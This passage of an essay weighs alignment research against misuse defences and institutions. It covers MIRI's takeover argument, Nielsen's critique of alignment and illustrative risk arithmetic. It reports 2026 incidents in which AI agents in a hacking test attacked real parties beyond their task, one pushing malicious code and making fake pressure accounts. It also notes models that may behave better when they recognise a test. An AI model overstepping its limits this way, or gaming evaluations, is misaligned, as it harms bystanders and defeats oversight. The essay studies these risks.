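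However, the same argument counts against the supersingleton, because nobody could undo a decision to give a machine permanent control of the world. If irreversible mistakes are the main thing to fear, people should be extremely reluctant to make that decision while they still have other ways to reduce the risk of attack.

Goldstein and Salib suggest a more cautious role for a superintelligence: it could propose policies and defend them in public, but not impose them. They doubt that it would have much effect if people found its ideas strange. People might be more willing to accept advice on stopping a pandemic, because nearly everyone already wants pandemics stopped. Human governments would still have to act on the advice in time.

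### Locking in one set of values

A supersingleton could also make one generation's values permanent. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could preserve a set of values indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib point out that this argument depends on a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power. They see no obvious path to one from today's democracies, where elections, rights and separated powers make it hard for anybody to dominate. But Torres's proposal would deliberately create such an institution.

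The danger doesn't require bad intentions. If Americans had built a superintelligence in 1800 and told it to preserve their Constitution unchanged, it might still be protecting slavery. Designers could instead tell it to follow people's values as those values changed. It would then have to decide whose values counted and which changes were improvements, and it might have enough influence over public opinion to produce the changes it expected.

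Goldstein and Salib are less worried about lock-in than many other writers because they think markets and democratic government could keep satisfying people's preferences even if moral progress stopped. They admit that this is less reassuring to anyone who thinks a good life depends on more than getting what one wants. The argument also offers little reassurance about a supersingleton, which might not keep democratic government.

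A superintelligence that only prevented mass murder would lock in much less, because elections could still decide everything else. Rost describes three ways its role could grow. Legislatures might give it more tasks because it did the first one well, a crisis might push it beyond its mandate, or it might find that its task overlapped with others. Preventing engineered pandemics, for example, could lead it to regulate medicine, farming and travel. Its designers could make the limits impossible to change, but then nobody could extend its mandate to cover a weapon they had failed to foresee.

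## Should these risks come before alignment work?

People usually worry about the control problem because a superintelligence with the wrong goals might wipe out humanity. Torres's chapter on the supersingleton adds "a novel reason" to prioritize it, which is that only a friendly superintelligence might be able to protect people from one another. If so, even someone sure that machines would never harm people should want researchers to solve the control problem quickly.

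If a friendly superintelligence were the only way to prevent collapse, alignment work should come first, because air filters and surveillance laws could only delay the collapse. But if such measures could keep the danger low for decades, Torres's argument would support alignment work only because aligned AI would help with this problem, as it would with many others.

### The case for alignment first

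Most people who put alignment first aren't thinking mainly about terrorists. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everybody. They also helped write *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which makes the case in four steps:

1. AI won't stop improving when it reaches the human level. In Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the worst professionals to never losing one against the best.
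2. A superintelligence would very probably act in pursuit of goals.
3. Those goals would very probably be the wrong ones.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal, since it would far surpass people in science, business and war.

Bensinger and colleagues conclude that if researchers build a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. Courts and elections wouldn't help, because they restrain people who are about as capable as everyone else.

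A little arithmetic shows why this could outweigh every other concern. Let *a* be the chance that misaligned AI takes over, and let *b* be the chance that people using AI bring about mass destruction or tyranny if it doesn't. The chance of avoiding both is

(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI takes over, and a 50% chance that liberal institutions fail if it doesn't. The chance of avoiding both is then 5%. Cutting the risk of institutional failure to 40% raises that chance only to 6%, while cutting the risk of takeover to 80% doubles it to 10%. Better institutions therefore achieve little if AI will probably take over anyway.

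But the formula is symmetrical. If *b* were 90% and *a* were 50%, improving defences and institutions would be the better choice by the same margin. So the case for putting alignment first depends on takeover being very likely as well as very bad.

Nobody can measure the risk of human extinction from AI. Bensinger and colleagues quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton putting it at 10% over 20 years, and on another occasion at more than 50%. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk above 10% within a decade. Franzen is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill each other.

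MIRI's writers rank misalignment as the greatest danger, but they don't think more alignment research is enough. They want a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" to avert the catastrophe, and much of the work they call for is political.

### Nielsen's case against alignment as the goal

Michael Nielsen also thinks an artificial superintelligence (ASI) might escape human control, but he treats this as one case of a broader danger. In *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025), he argues that the destructive power ASI would give its users matters most, whether those users were people or machines.

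Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence to design and release a deadly virus. An aligned system would refuse. But armies, open-source developers and people who object to any limits on knowledge would build systems that wouldn't refuse, and they could reuse the techniques that made the first system safe. He also thinks unrestricted systems are easier to build, because developers can check a system's understanding of reality against the world, while guardrails depend on people agreeing about which truths are too dangerous.

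The same knowledge can be both useful and deadly. Quantum mechanics helped produce semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also nuclear weapons. Nielsen doubts that people could have had the benefits without the weapons.

Nielsen's other complaint is that alignment is largely "market-supplied safety", safety that companies pay for because it helps them sell things. In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where users quickly taught it to post racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. Nielsen thinks this failure encouraged later companies to develop ways to control their models' behavior.

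Nielsen's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In basic RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano helped develop the technique from the mid-2010s. It made ChatGPT far more polite than earlier chatbots, which often said offensive things, and Nielsen thinks it was crucial to the product's launch. ChatGPT's success then helped start a race to build superintelligence. A technique meant to make AI safer may therefore have brought more dangerous AI closer. Christiano discussed the work's effects in a 2023 essay, which Nielsen found thoughtful but unconvincing.

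This history makes the worry plausible, but it can't show how much later the race would have started without RLHF. Other companies were also building large language models, and one of them might have found another way to make a chatbot pleasant to use.

Nielsen would rather people worked on what he calls external alignment, which means making the world outside the AI system safe. He suggests that anyone choosing a project ask whether it makes AI companies more powerful or helps the rest of society govern and defend itself. He thinks an additional person would nearly always do better to choose the second kind of work. He restates the alignment problem as how a civilisation can keep itself safe enough to flourish "while preserving humane values", a problem it would have to solve again with each new source of danger.

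### Nielsen answers his critics

In a June 2025 postscript to the essay, Nielsen responded to the many readers who had taken him to mean that nobody should align AI. He thinks aligned AI is necessary for safety, but that treating alignment as the whole goal can make people less safe. He compared this to a swimmer with weak arms who hopes to reach the Olympics. Stronger arms would help, but a swimmer who only lifted weights would eventually get worse at swimming.

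The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes raised a harder objection, that if one superintelligence is going to end up in charge of the world, its alignment matters more than anything else. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be only part of the larger goal, and that companies will keep paying for it. He also suspected that alignment work had made rule by a single superintelligence less likely, but had brought forward the date when it would happen if it did.

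This reply only partly answers Byrnes. Calling alignment a subsidiary goal doesn't make it less urgent if everything else depends on it, so the reply rests mostly on the idea that companies will pay for the right kind of alignment.

Another objection is that institutions have adapted to growing destructive power before. Somebody in 5000 BC who learned that individuals would one day have 1,000 times as much destructive power might have expected universal ruin. Instead, people developed the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers. Nielsen accepts that better government helped a lot, but he thinks it would be foolish to assume that institutions will improve fast enough this time.

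He is much less certain about what to do. He suggests work on governance, defensive technology, and pausing or slowing AI, but sees no complete path to safety. Even this work will probably need increasing help from AI, which would strengthen the same companies. Still, he believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

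### The case for working on both

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that some problems other than alignment will arrive before there is an aligned superintelligence to help solve them. The paper rejects the view that everything depends on alignment, in which either alignment fails and humanity loses control for good, or it succeeds and people use aligned AI to solve all their other problems.

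They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They estimate that each year, AI companies were getting about ten times more work out of the same computing power and had about 2.5 times more computing power to run their models. Together, these would multiply AI research effort by 25 each year (10 × 2.5), while human research effort grows by only about 4%. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort should therefore start to grow far faster.

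Institutions wouldn't speed up to match faster research. If the events of the past century had happened ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. This is a reason to prepare institutions in advance, although it depends on AI speeding up the whole research process, including slow experiments.

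MacAskill and Moorhouse would leave some problems, such as nanotechnology, mostly until later, because better AI could help with them by then. They would work now on problems that arrive early, and on solutions that stop being available once somebody has won the race to superintelligence. For example, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future power to a 20% chance of all of it. They could agree in advance to share power, but whichever country built superintelligence first would then have little reason to sign.

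Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants work on several dangers at once. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) discusses five: AI systems acting on their own, misuse for destruction, misuse to seize power, economic disruption, and indirect effects that are hard to foresee. Amodei considers technical alignment work vital but thinks governments must act too. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) found his remedies more valuable than his warnings.

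Amodei also has a commercial reason to favour an approach that lets Anthropic keep building AI. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but Nielsen worries about this kind of incentive.

### What AI systems did in 2026

In 2026, misalignment caused real incidents. On July 28, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a test of AI agents' hacking skills. It had run one security challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs an agent took unauthorised action on the internet against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

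Anthropic's Mythos 5 went furthest, submitting malicious code to a software project and creating fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that the attack did no real-world harm, but treated it as an alignment failure because the model had exceeded the limits of its task.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the scenario in simulations to find out why it happened. Mythos 5 often decided that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5.

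Newer models still have this problem. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model made such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) also points to OpenAI agents that got onto the internet without permission and began hacking other companies in July.

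The institute deliberately made its July test permissive by giving the agents internet access and turning off some safety filters, so 8% isn't an estimate of how often agents attack people in ordinary use. The agents were also trying to complete a hacking task, a much narrower goal than ruling the world. But the incident is good evidence that current training doesn't reliably keep a capable agent within its instructions.

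In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic considered severe hidden misalignment very unlikely, but conceded that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed. Models that recognise a test could behave better during it than they usually do.

METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked Anthropic's reasoning in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the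 report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but didn't remove anything.

If the models were safe mostly because they were weak, that safety won't last as they improve. This strengthens the case for alignment work but doesn't show that it should come first.

### Does alignment work speed up AI?

The 2026 incidents slowed at least some development. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning, a stage of training, to improve safety. Nielsen could take this as support, because if misbehaving models slow companies down, techniques that fix the misbehaviour let them go faster.

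But alignment work also includes finding and explaining misbehaviour, such as by testing models for hidden goals or investigating why an agent attacked a stranger. This work can give companies and governments a reason to slow down. Nielsen's objection is therefore much stronger against making models more pleasant to use than against finding out whether they are dangerous.

How much alignment work speeds up the arrival of dangerous AI also matters. Suppose the world needs ten years to build good defences against engineered diseases. If alignment work brings dangerous AI forward by three months, the world would lose 2.5% of that time, which might be worth accepting for a much lower risk of takeover. A three-year speed-up would take away 30%. No one has a good estimate of how large the speed-up would be.

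### Can refusals survive copying and retraining?

Users can often remove the refusals from an open-weight model, so a closed model's refusals hold attackers back only until open models match its capabilities. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

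A closed model's refusals may therefore keep a given hacking ability away from attackers for only about half a year. These figures support Nielsen's view that alignment can't prevent misuse by itself, but they don't apply to biology, where the gap could be larger or smaller.

An attacker needs only one capable model that will help, so the least restricted model matters most for the risk of attacks. It matters less for the risk of takeover if the first superintelligence could quickly become more powerful than everyone else combined. In that case, the superintelligence's own alignment would matter most, and what other people did to weaker models might hardly matter. But if several groups reached superintelligence at about the same time, each would have to align its own system, and one careless group could be enough to cause disaster.

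Some defenders of alignment suggest training a superintelligence never to develop technologies that human institutions can't handle. This could work if every superintelligence followed the rule. Otherwise it would leave the most cautious developers without weapons that their rivals could build.

### Which danger comes first?

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to use AI to seize power before AI could seize power for itself. A general or a president already has soldiers, money and legal authority, so an AI system helping one of them would have less to do than one starting from nothing. If a power grab succeeded, nobody could ask a later, aligned superintelligence to undo it, because the superintelligence would belong to the people who had seized power.

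This is a good argument about which danger comes first, but the gap between them could be short. Bensinger and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. Progress has since accelerated. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

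Mass attacks by small groups are harder to place in this order. AI agents already help criminals break into computers, but the evidence that AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory is still weak. Small attacks are therefore likely to come well before any takeover, but an attack that devastated civilisation might not come so early.

What to work on first depends on how much time is left compared with how long the work takes, not on which risk arrives first. A country may need 20 years to improve the air in its buildings, so it should start long before an engineered pandemic looks likely. Alignment research could take just as long, and if superintelligence arrives in three years, that research should have started long ago.

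### Which work gets too little attention?

An extra person usually achieves more where few others are working. Nielsen thinks this favours governance and defence, because companies will always pay people to do what the market wants. He points out that AI companies spend more on technical alignment as they grow, and that their researchers then come to dominate discussions of safety.

But his point that companies provide safety when customers quickly notice its absence is also a good reason to worry about alignment. Customers would notice a rude chatbot immediately, whereas a misaligned system might behave well for years while it was weak and then harm everyone at once, before anybody had a reason to complain.

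Companies may spend plenty on making their products polite and obedient, and far too little on finding out whether a much more capable system is hiding something. Cotra supports this concern, describing the science of loss-of-control risk as "nascent" and saying it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment tests.

Some kinds of defence are also more neglected than others. Banks already pay for secure software because they lose money when thieves break in, so one more person might do more good by working on clean air in schools.

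### Would aligned AI repair institutions?

Aligned AI could help governments with many tasks that their institutions now do badly. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it could check facts, forecast the effects of new laws and help rival countries reach agreements. In a negotiation, for example, each side's AI system could reveal secrets to the other, agree on a deal and then forget everything except the terms.

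But rulers would still have to want good advice. Governments can already listen to impartial experts, yet MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that officials often choose advisers for their loyalty, ideology or personal connections. A president who ignored inconvenient economists might also ignore an inconvenient AI model, or ask for a more agreeable one.

Even a perfectly aligned AI could help its owner cancel an election, so the risk also depends on whose aims the AI serves. Nielsen expects that unless one organisation dominates all the others, many groups will build superintelligent systems that serve conflicting aims. He thinks that would be likely to lead to disaster without much better ways of governing them.

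Torres's friendly superintelligence would therefore need more than alignment in this ordinary sense, because it would have to protect people even from its owner.

### How the ranking can flip

The formula (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) can show how these disagreements affect the choice. Suppose a funder can pay for either a team working on alignment or an equally expensive team working on defence and institutions. The alignment team would remove some share of the takeover risk *a*, while the other team would remove some share of the misuse risk *b*. All the numbers in this table are invented for illustration:

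| | Takeover risk (*a*) | Share alignment removes | Misuse risk (*b*) | Share defence removes | Gain from alignment | Gain from defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover is likely | 50% | 2% | 10% | 4% | 0.90 points | 0.20 points |
| Takeover is likely, but alignment is very hard | 50% | 0.2% | 10% | 4% | 0.09 points | 0.20 points |
| Misuse is likelier | 10% | 2% | 30% | 4% | 0.14 points | 1.08 points |
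| The risks are equal | 20% | 3% | 20% | 3% | 0.48 points | 0.48 points |

Each gain is the increase in the chance of avoiding both disasters. In the top row, for example, alignment work lowers *a* from 50% to 49%, which raises the chance of avoiding both from 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% to 0.51 × 0.9 = 45.9%.

The first two rows have the same risks, with takeover five times as likely as misuse. Defence is still the better choice in the second row because the alignment team achieves so little. Somebody who agrees with MIRI about the danger could therefore decide to work on something other than alignment research.

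Side effects can matter even more. If alignment work also speeds up AI and so raises the misuse risk by half a percentage point, the gain in the top row falls from 0.90 points to about 0.65, and the work is still worth doing. But in the row where misuse is more likely, a gain of 0.14 points becomes a loss of about 0.31, and the work makes the world more dangerous, as Nielsen fears. If refusals instead lowered the misuse risk by half a point, the gain in that row would rise to about 0.59 points, still well below the 1.08 points from defence.

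The formula simplifies by treating a permanent dictatorship and everyone's death as equally bad, which many people would dispute. It also assumes that work on one risk doesn't affect the other, though much of the available work affects both.

### Work that reduces both dangers

A model's refusal to help somebody make a virus comes from alignment training. That training may not survive on someone else's computer, but it does stop people from misusing the model that the company runs. In AISI's July test, misalignment also produced the kind of computer attack that people fear from criminals, although no human had asked for it. Software that watches AI agents for unauthorised hacking could catch both criminals' attacks and those caused by misalignment.

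Defence can also help if alignment fails. A misaligned system trying to release a disease might have to order DNA, so a company that screens orders could block it as it would block a terrorist. Secure software would make it harder for the system to copy itself onto other computers. Bensinger and colleagues would probably object that a superintelligence would find a way around such defences, but the defences could still stop weaker systems and give people some warning.

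Slowing down AI is another shared aim. MIRI wants strong government action, Nielsen considers a pause or slowdown worth working on, and Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends generally trying to slow the intelligence explosion. A slowdown would give alignment researchers more time and institutions longer to adapt. But it could also require governments to monitor who is training powerful models, which would bring back some of the problems of surveillance and concentrated power.

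Work on these risks and alignment work probably overlap most in training AI to refuse unlawful orders. If AI takes over the work of soldiers and police, it could also take over their role in stopping a coup, but only if developers train it to disobey in the right cases. A system that only obeyed might help a president arrest judges. Forethought recommends work on an AI system's values as well as on keeping it under control and open to correction.

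However, a system that disobeys is also harder to correct. It might mistake a lawful order for an unlawful one, or resist engineers trying to repair its values. It could refuse to arrest judges while still letting authorised people shut it down, but someone would have to decide who was authorised, and a president planning a coup would try to obtain that authority.
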